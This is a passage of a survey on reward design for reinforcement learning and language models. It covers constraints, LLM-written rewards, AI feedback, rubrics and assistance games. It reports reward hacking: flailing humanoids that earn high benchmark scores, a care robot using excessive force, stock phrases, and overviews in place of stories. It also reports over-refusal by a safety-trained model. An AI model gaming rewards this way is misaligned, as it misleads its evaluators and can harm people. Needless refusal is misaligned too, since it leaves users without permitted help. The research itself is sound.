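Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, trained a six-legged, wheeled robot to stand up with no reward function, using only limits on its final pose, falls, contact with the floor, leg speed and tilt. Five hand-written reward functions failed at the task, but each had only one term for the pose and one for falling, and the researchers don't claim that no reward function could work.

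### The settings that remain

Using limits doesn't necessarily reduce the number of settings.

| | Terms in the reward | Limits | Settings for enforcing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, arena | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Panchal and colleagues | at least 8 | 8 | at least 4 |

The four enforcement settings in the arena were the multipliers' learning rate, their starting value, the number of steps between updates and the amount of data in each update. Penalties would have needed only five weights for the same five requirements. The case for limits therefore depends on the three parts of ease of tuning other than the number of settings, which are sensitivity, transfer and the amount of search required.

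Ramirez and colleagues tested how sensitive penalties and constraints are to their settings, using a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the constrained method's multiplier. None of the penalty weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained model was also more accurate, at 84% compared with 74% for the penalty model that came closest to the target. A finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a good penalty weight, but the designer wouldn't have known to look there. The result may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning, where measurements of the constrained quantity are noisier.

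A bad step size, like a bad learning rate, does not change the objective, so the designer can see that the agent has missed the stated limit and try again. A penalty has no stated limit, so someone can relax a requirement by lowering its weight and describe the change as hyperparameter tuning.

Evidence is mixed on whether settings transfer across robots and environments. Kim and colleagues used the same two enforcement settings for all seven robots. When they made either setting ten times larger, the robot broke one of its limits, and when they made one of them ten times smaller, it became too cautious. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a different update rule, states that existing rules need retuning for each environment.

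In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier needed an upper bound. To set it, the researchers tested eight fixed penalties between 0.3 and 1,000, looking for the largest that kept at least 75% of the unpenalised return. In one environment, no tested value met that threshold, so they used the closest. This process is much like the search over reward weights that multipliers are supposed to replace.

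### Conflicting limits and unstable penalties

Limits can contradict each other, in which case no policy can satisfy them all, whereas a weighted reward always produces some compromise. Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit by forbidding their character, for 7.5 million steps, to touch the ground. The multiplier on this limit kept growing until it far outweighed everything else, and training collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. When the agent is breaking a limit, Kim and colleagues instead loosen that limit to just above the agent's current level, then tighten it as the agent improves.

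Ramirez and colleagues point out that a growing multiplier can be useful because it often shows which limit is impossible to meet. Limits can also be possible to meet together but hard for an agent to learn to meet, as the five requirements in the arena were. Huang and colleagues warn that combining an energy limit with others can restrict a humanoid's search too much, since humanoids have less room for error than four-legged robots.

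Multipliers can also oscillate. In the heating example, a step size of 1 would make the multiplier alternate between 0 and 2, and the heating time would alternate between eight hours and four. A step size of 0.05 would avoid this, but the agent would still heat for 6.7 hours after ten updates.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a method from industrial control to dampen the swings. The basic rule adjusts the multiplier based only on the accumulated excess over the limit. Their method also takes into account the current excess and whether the cost is rising or falling. They report better performance and less sensitivity to settings. But the method adds settings of its own, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for constrained agents, warns that the multiplier can become unstable or respond too slowly if these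 are poorly chosen.

The basic rule also reacts late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty can stay at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, and that delayed measurements make the lag worse. Kim and colleagues avoid this with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the agent approaches a limit.

### Averages and measurements

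The standard formulation limits only the expected cost. In the stone house, an agent could heat for twelve hours, but only every other day. This would average six hours of heating and eight hours of comfort a day, whereas heating for six hours every day would give only six hours of comfort. The alternating schedule is the best solution to the problem as written, but it would leave the owner cold every other day.

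Designers can partly avoid this by limiting how often something bad happens, such as the share of days with more than seven hours of heating. Kim and colleagues set limits on joint angles, speeds and torques, and allowed violations 2.5% of the time because zero is hard to achieve when events are random. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the physical Raibo robot violated each limit at most 0.7% of the time. A stricter approach gives every state its own multiplier, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that using a neural network to supply these multipliers makes oscillation worse.

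A limit also needs something to measure. A designer can't count violations of "drive considerately" without first deciding what counts as inconsiderate. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tries to supply the missing measure with a model that scores images of the agent's behaviour against a written description of what to avoid. The score helps to adjust the multiplier, alongside the measured cost. This adds two settings, a reference level for the score and a weight for combining it with the measured cost, so the designer again has to guess how much one quantity should count relative to another.

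Penalties need measurements too, so they don't solve this problem. They are often the better choice when the designer can measure something but has no particular level in mind. Ramirez and colleagues recommend them for soft preferences, where a limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the designer intends. A robot's owner may want it to use less energy without caring whether it uses 40 watts or 45. If a limit of 45 watts is easy to meet, the multiplier falls to zero and the robot has no reason to use less.

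## Objectives written in plain language

Designers often know what they want before they know how to measure it. They can describe it in words and have a language model turn the description into reward code or grade the agent's behaviour against it. Advocates claim that both approaches save people from writing rewards or labelling behaviour, and that they can change the objective later just by editing the text.

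### Reward code from a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that reward designers usually go through by hand. Their program works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without its reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each reward function that runs without errors.
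3. The program scores each policy on the task metric and keeps the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran it five times for each task, so a single task could take up to 400 training runs.

The summary matters because a poor score alone doesn't show GPT-4 which reward term to change. Without the summary, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. For a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 adjusted how sharply the reward responded to rotation, changed the formula for the distance between fingers and object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

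The experiments compared Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated tasks with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, which is a strong baseline. According to the paper's summary, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure seems to include ties, because it matches the 24 tasks on which Eureka did better or about as well. The paper reports an average improvement of 52% after normalising the scores.

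The comparison was biased in both directions. The learning algorithm used settings that suited the human rewards. But Eureka could search through hundreds of rewards for the one with the highest task metric, and it is unclear how many versions the human designers tried.

On a selection of tasks, Eureka did better still when it started from the human-written reward, even where that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but worse at combining them into a reward. If so, a designer with a half-working reward should give it to the language model instead of starting again.

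### Ranking videos of the results

Eureka needs a task metric to choose between rewards, and some tasks have none. *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the metric with a person's choices. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six rewards, reinforcement learning trains an agent with each, and the person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the rewards used to train those two agents and writes six more.

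Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues compared this with PEBBLE, the preference-based method described earlier, which learned a reward model from up to 15,000 simulated comparisons. They also tested 30 rewards that the language model wrote without any feedback. The table gives the best score from five experiments, where higher is better.

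| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 simulated comparisons | Language model, no feedback | ICPL, 49 simulated comparisons | ICPL, human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

The language model needed far fewer labels than PEBBLE, mainly because it could already write a roughly suitable reward for running or turning an object, rather than because it learned more from each comparison. It beat PEBBLE on all four tasks before receiving any human comparisons. Comparisons then helped noticeably on the four-legged robot and the Shadow hand, but hardly at all on the other two tasks. Only five volunteers took part in these trials, and the scores varied a lot between runs.

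Comparisons helped more when the task, making a humanoid jump like a person, had no obvious metric. Most rewards produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that bent both legs but never left the ground. Selecting by height would have discarded that attempt, but later rounds turned it into a two-legged jump, which 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred to the best result without feedback.

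The volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained. At four seconds each, 49 comparisons take about three minutes, but they are spread over most of a day.

### Six methods at equal training budgets

Many variants of Eureka followed, most of them tested in their own set-ups. For example, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* that a search gets stuck too early if it keeps only the best reward from each round. Their method stores every reward in a tree so that it can return to an earlier branch, and they report better results than existing methods across 17 tasks.

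*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, tests such claims under the same conditions. Its benchmark, BIRD, expresses 14 published methods as settings of one program. The researchers ran six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks from four collections, using Claude Opus 5 to write all the rewards.

| Method | How it chooses and improves rewards |
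|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best reward from each round |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of all earlier rewards |
| REvolve | Keeps several populations of rewards and recombines them |
| R* | Moves terms between rewards and refits their weights |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and can reject it before training |
| RDA | Has a model score images of the agent, without using the task metric |

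Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, usually for a million environment steps each, while CARD trained only four policies. REvolve did best on three of the collections and came second to RDA on the fourth. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by a clear margin, so Eureka's simple rule of keeping the best reward was competitive with most of its successors. RF-Agent ran for five rounds instead of its usual 11, which may have hurt its tree search more than the other methods.

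The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off in nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by the agent's success at the task
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still look clearly helpful by chance when judged by 95% confidence intervals. So one of the four that looked clearly helpful might be a fluke, but probably not all of them. Several of the researchers' own ideas made little difference.

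To test whether the benefits of simple choices add up, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tasks, mostly changing one thing at a time. The resulting method, ERA-U, raised the success rate on those tasks by 21 percentage points over RDA. A variant called ERA-S ranks rewards using the benchmark's reward instead of a model's judgement. ERA-S and ERA-U came first and second in the overall ranking, and kept those places when the researchers excluded every task used during development. However, other methods had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks that distinguished between the methods.

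BIRD compares automated methods with each other, not with hand-written rewards, so it can't update Eureka's result against human designers.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers also rated 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores on simple manipulation tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot cares for a patient, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl.

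Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs. To check that this wasn't an oddity of training, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards. In the care tasks, a policy for scratching an itch scored well although it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

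Only two people rated the results, both of whom helped to write the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). Few people would dispute the humanoid results, however, since 70 of 73 ratings gave the lowest possible score. Such failures also occur with rewards that people write, as the benchmark's reward was hand-written and the automated search found its gaps. "Walk forward" doesn't mention flailing, and a method that searches harder for a high score will probably find more of what the description left out.

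The model that judged images of the agents was less reliable when the policies were good. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human ratings were, but its ratings of good policies were about 0.42 away on average, while the human ratings stayed about 0.23 away. Some of the model's disagreement may have been justified, since some high scores were undeserved, but people also rated policies with high scores and stayed closer. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets a less reliable signal as its policies improve. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid whether the robot had done the task, and the researchers noticed this only when they looked at the videos.

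### The cost in training runs

These methods require less of a designer's attention but more training runs. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four reward functions each, whereas a search takes 30 training runs with ICPL, 40 in BIRD, and up to 80 with Eureka, or 400 counting its repeats.

The totals in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* imply that one search took about 24 GPU hours on the humanoid tasks and seven or eight on the care tasks, plus roughly 1.5 million tokens of language-model use. This costs little compared with a few days of an engineer's pay. The runs in each round can happen in parallel, so with enough machines 40 runs take only as long as five. But 40 million steps would take 46 days on a physical robot that manages ten steps a second, so these methods are practical mainly where a fast simulator exists.

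Most training runs test rewards that nobody will use. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight rewards that all looked reasonable enough to train on. Training on them produced success rates from 0% to 89%.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid some of this waste. It asks the language model for many rewards, counts how often each term recurs, and removes duplicates before training. It then sets the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a numerical search that uses earlier results to pick the next values to try, because language models are poor at this kind of tuning. The paper reports better rewards and a more efficient search on 35 tasks.

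Filtering out plainly bad rewards may save less training as language models improve. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers tested whether each new reward function gave an expert policy more reward than a random one, and the test rejected none of about 600 candidates. Reducing the number of runs looks more promising. CARD used about a tenth of the environment steps and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected. They also tried different ways to arrange 16 training runs on ten tasks, from a single round of 16 rewards to 16 rounds of one. The arrangement hardly mattered on seven of the tasks, so a team with an easy task could skip the feedback between rounds and do all its runs in one large batch.

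### Preference labels from a model

No formula measures whether an answer is polite or a refusal is kind, so developers of language models usually have a model grade the text directly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this approach at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 principles. One asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training had three stages:

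1. A model that was helpful but not yet safe answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote its answers according to principles drawn at random, and a second model learned to copy the rewritten answers.
2. The second model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one in each pair, again according to a random principle.
3. The choices trained a reward model, together with human choices about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning followed as in ordinary RLHF.

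The feedback model supplied all 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, so the method saved human labor only on the harmlessness half of the objective.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and nearly as helpful. But Bai and colleagues had collected the human labels under older instructions, which tended to favour evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, they told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the objection, so training on the older labels encouraged answers that scored worse. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do, but it illustrates well how labels go out of date when developers change their minds.

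Training for too long caused reward hacking, in which the assistant became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusing or overreacting. They thought this improved the behaviour but didn't measure the effect.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human labels more directly, on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) performed about as well as RLHF on all three. They also tried having a language model score responses during reinforcement learning, without training a reward model first, and this worked better than their standard version of RLAIF. It removes a stage of training, but the language model then has to score every response the policy produces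 during reinforcement learning.

AI and human labels can lead to similar average performance and still disagree on individual cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, treats AI labels as a cheap substitute for human ones and examines how their bias affects what the policy learns. More labels from the same model reduce random error but not the bias. The review describes recent work that combines many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones to correct the bias.

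### Rules that a model can check

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves most of the decision to the grader. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the decision into small factual questions. Their work at OpenAI used statements such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true of a response, and the rewards add up as

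R_total = R_RM + Σ w_i φ_i

where R_RM is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and w_i is the weight of statement i. Suppose an apology has a weight of 1 and judgmental language a weight of −2. A refusal with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, while an equally apologetic lecture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 loses 1.0.

An algorithm fits these weights, so nobody has to guess them. The researchers wrote rules that rank types of response. For example, a polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, and both rank above harmful content. A language model then generated examples of each type, and the algorithm fitted the weights to reproduce the ranking, a step that takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

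The baseline used human safety labels. Trained annotators rated nearly 27,000 responses, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. Members of the research team then judged the finished models without knowing which was which.

| Training for safety | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
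| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. On this score, a model with no safety training beat the one trained on human labels. A developer who cares more about unsafe answers would rank them differently. On 790 risky prompts from real conversations, an automatic check rated 69% of responses safe with helpfulness training only, 96% with rules and almost 100% with human labels.

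Much of the human-label model's trouble came from having too few labeled examples of bad refusals. After the first training run, it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers fixed the data, but the final model was still too cautious. With better coverage, human labels might have done as well as the rules. Rules make coverage easier because a model can generate an example of any fault that somebody has named.

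Mu and colleagues needed only 518 hand-labelled responses to tune the grader's instructions, but they marked every relevant statement as true or false for each response. At roughly 13 to 18 statements per response, that took about 7,600 judgements. When they also cut the baseline's human safety data to 518 responses, the baseline did slightly worse than the rules on both safety and needless refusals. Different people had labelled the two sets, so the comparison is only approximate.

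The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the next largest only 75%. Smaller graders led to more needless refusals.

### Rubrics and checklists for each question

A single set of rules suits a safety policy, but a good answer to a medical question and a good poem have to meet very different criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four categories: essential, important, optional or pitfall. A response that omits an essential point, such as a safety check, is invalid, while an optional point may concern only style.

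Suppose a rubric for answers to a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for explaining why and 1 for being brief. A short answer that gives the advice without the reason earns 6 out of 9. A check against a known answer would give it only 1 or 0. The rubric saves people from comparing responses, but somebody has to supply the reference answers, which may be expensive in medicine or law.

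*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extracts requirements from the user's instruction. It favours requirements that each cover a single point and that a program or model can check objectively, because rewarding a bad response often does more damage in reinforcement learning than rejecting a good one.

The paper compares two ways of producing checklists. Asking a language model directly for a checklist gave more natural wording. Showing the model some candidate responses first gave checklists that were more objective and better overall, probably because real mistakes are easier to list than imagined ones. GPT-4o made these judgements, so they reflect another language model's preferences. The paper's title states that checklists are better than reward models, but the checklists were open to reward hacking too. In early experiments, the policy sometimes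 learned to write an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. For example, an overview of a story can mention the required characters, setting and ending without telling the story.

Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes experiments in which combining automatic checks for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, other researchers added criteria that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which checking only the answer would miss. These criteria still depend on the grader recognising the fault, and a policy in training will produce many more attempts to get past the grader than a person could review.

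### The price of changing a sentence

Mu and colleagues describe a problem that should be easier to fix by editing text than by collecting new human labels. Some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm preferred those with the telephone number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting this in human labels means finding the affected comparisons and collecting new ones, while written rules could need only one extra line about the user's location.

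If each rating took a minute, relabelling all 27,000 would take the annotators about 450 hours, but a change to one topic might affect only a small part of the data. Editing a rule also takes work, because someone must check that the grader interprets it correctly, refit the weights and test for conflicts with the other rules. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model would have to redo its comparisons, and the reward model would need retraining.

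Both approaches then require another round of reinforcement learning and another evaluation. Evaluating a model after rewriting a principle still requires human comparisons, and Bai and colleagues collected 18,409 of them to evaluate 24 versions of their models, or about 770 per version. With reward code, editing the description can mean a new search with dozens of training runs, although starting from the old reward should shorten the search.

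Revising an objective written in plain language almost certainly requires fewer new human labels, but nobody seems to have measured how many hours or how much money this saves. Bai and colleagues give shorter revision times as a reason for their method, and Mu and colleagues claim "ease of updating", but neither group timed a revision. Mu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The language model trained with the combined reward was safer and refused 10% fewer harmless requests, without any relabelling of the old data. A proper trial would have two teams make the same policy change, one by editing written rules and the other by collecting new labels, and count the hours each needed for its model to pass the same human evaluation.

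## Agents that remain uncertain about the objective

Editing a written objective fixes only the mistakes that somebody has noticed. A designer can also build an agent that expects its objective to contain mistakes. Such an agent treats both the stated reward and people's actions as evidence about what the designer wants. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, an ordinary robot changes course, but an uncertain one also revises its estimate of what the person cares about. Advocates claim that this avoids redesign when the environment changes and spares people unnecessary questions.

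### Reading a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer's reward works well in the environments the designer had in mind. The divide-and-conquer method described earlier applies the same assumption to several rewards at once. For a single reward, let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, M̃ the training environment, and φ̃ the average feature totals of an agent that follows w̃ there.

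With β again standing for the designer's assumed competence, the probability of each candidate w for the true weights is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just by scoring all behaviour highly.

Suppose a robot trains on a map of grass and dirt, and its designer could have written only two rewards, one that makes it walk round the grass and one that makes it cut across. The designer wrote the first. Walking round is worth 2 points more than cutting across if the owner minds grass, and 2 points less otherwise. With β = 1, the written reward raises the probability that the owner minds grass from 50% to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The training map contains no lava, so candidate rewards that penalise lava explain the written reward as well as those that don't. Their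 probability therefore doesn't change, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

The robot still needs a way to use this uncertainty. Maximising the expected reward would ignore it, because that is the same as planning with the average of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of candidate weights w_i and chose the route with the highest value of

Σ_t min_i w_i · φ(s_t)

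which scores every square on the route by its worst case.

They tested this on grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava, after training on maps with none. In the simplest test, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave lava an arbitrary weight. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In two harder tests, the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The simulated designer had fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, directly in one test and through a terrain classifier in the other.

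Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the uncertain robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The method worked about as well with raw measurements as in the simple tests. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as the target.

The task metric was the share of runs that entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The paper acknowledges that worst-case planning would also keep the robot away from a pot of gold, and suggests using the uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

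Worst-case planning also requires the designer to choose a zero point, because adding a constant to a feature can reverse a cautious planner's choice, even though it doesn't affect an ordinary planner. The researchers compared three zero points in a preliminary test and used the best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. No real designers took part, so the experiments can't show how many hours of reward writing the method saves.

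### Assistance games

A written reward is a single piece of evidence, whereas a person working alongside a robot supplies more all the time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game:

⟨S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible objectives, P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and objective, and γ is the discount factor. Only the human knows the true objective θ, but both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The best pair of policies has the highest expected return, averaged over the possible objectives.

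After each human action, the robot updates its probabilities b for the possible objectives:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

where π_H is the human's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar, but it treats the human as an expert to watch, and assumes that they act as if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the human can choose actions that teach. Nobody has to reward the robot for learning or the human for teaching, because both do so whenever it raises the shared return.

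In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes any combination of two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. If the human considers only the value of her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands this as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

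Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards were. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot learned the rewards better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited other good spots. This suggests that a team could learn more from each demonstration by asking people to show the robot what matters, although the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn.

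### What an answer is worth

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) claims three practical benefits for this approach: asking only questions that matter, acting usefully before the objective is settled, and learning from ordinary behaviour. All three can be derived from the definition of the approach. A question that can't change any later action takes time and adds nothing to the return, so the best policy doesn't ask it. The agent can immediately take an action that is good under every likely objective. Any human action that is more probable under some objectives than others changes the probabilities the agent assigns to them. But these arguments describe the best policy, and only experiments can show whether a policy someone has built behaves this way.

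The value of a question has a standard formula, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language-model agents. If U(θ, a) is the value of action a under objective θ, then acting on the current probabilities b is worth

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

and a question q is worth

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where b_y is the agent's set of probabilities after answer y. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds the cost of interrupting the user, and otherwise acts.

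Suppose a thermostat assigns a 70% probability to its owner wanting 68°F this evening and a 30% probability to their wanting 72°F. The right setting scores 10 points and the wrong one scores 4. Choosing 68°F without asking has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If the thermostat asks first and the owner answers truthfully, the expected score rises to 10, a gain of 1.8 points.

The thermostat could also wait half an hour to see whether the owner puts on a jumper. Suppose an owner who wants 72°F puts one on 80% of the time, and an owner who wants 68°F does so 10% of the time. Seeing a jumper raises the chance that the owner wants 72°F from 30% to 77%, and not seeing one lowers it to 9%. The thermostat would then choose correctly 87% of the time, which is worth 9.2 before subtracting anything for the delay.

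| Situation | Cost of asking | Cost of waiting | Act now | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner is free | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 8.7 | Ask |
| Owner is on the phone | 2 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 | Wait |
| Owner is on the phone and guests are arriving | 2 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | Act |

Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If the wrong setting were worth 9 points instead of 4, the answer would remove just as much uncertainty but would be worth only 0.3 points, so the thermostat shouldn't ask even when the owner is free. Asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold would treat both cases the same.

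### Tests with language models

Dong and colleagues compared the formula with such thresholds on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. A language model estimated the probabilities and simulated the user's possible answers. The formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question, with gains of up to 1.36 points when the penalty was high.

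The main benefit is easier tuning, since a confidence threshold has to be retuned whenever the task or the penalty for asking a question changes. The paper calls its method parameter-free, but somebody still has to set the value of a correct diagnosis and the penalty for each question. These numbers define a trade-off, much as reward weights do, though the burden of an interruption may be easier to estimate than a good confidence threshold.

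*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also covers users who correct the agent after it acts. If the thermostat's owner can fix a wrong setting almost at once, losing 1 point in total, acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 points, which is more than asking is worth even when the owner isn't busy.

On a benchmark of household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by around 6 percentage points. When users could easily correct its answers, it often inferred that a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and generally asked for less clarification when set to reason for longer.

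These results are good evidence that weighing the value of a question can save users' time, but the users were language models too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test somewhat harder by giving the agent a different model of the user from the one that ran the benchmark. Real users may still misunderstand a question, answer carelessly or stop using a system that interrupts them. The method also picks the best of several candidate actions, which may explain some of the gain. It needs no training but takes more computing time per decision, because it simulates answers before asking anything. With five candidate questions and four simulated answers to each, for example, the agent would have to work out what to do in 20 simulated conversations.

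### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistance game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players earn 1 point when either correctly places or breaks a block, and both lose 1 point when either makes a mistake.

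PPO, the standard algorithm described earlier, failed at this. A simulated builder placed or broke 200 blocks on average when working alone and 203 with a PPO assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Changes to the reward and the training loss reduced the builder's total only to 191.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from action:

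1. A neural network watches the game so far and predicts which type of block belongs in each position.
2. The same network predicts what the person will do next.
3. A search algorithm, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses both predictions to simulate possible moves and choose one.
4. Training improves the predictions and teaches the network to choose the moves that the search favours.

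This reduced the builder's total from 200 actions to 158. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the finished assistant doesn't need the extra computing time.

The researchers then used a more realistic simulated builder to compare the method with two common ways of training assistants. The first baseline is a model that predicts the person's next action and takes it for them when confident, much as code-completion tools do. The second is the same model, fine-tuned to copy an expert human assistant.

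| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | House completed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | none |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained in an assistance game | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

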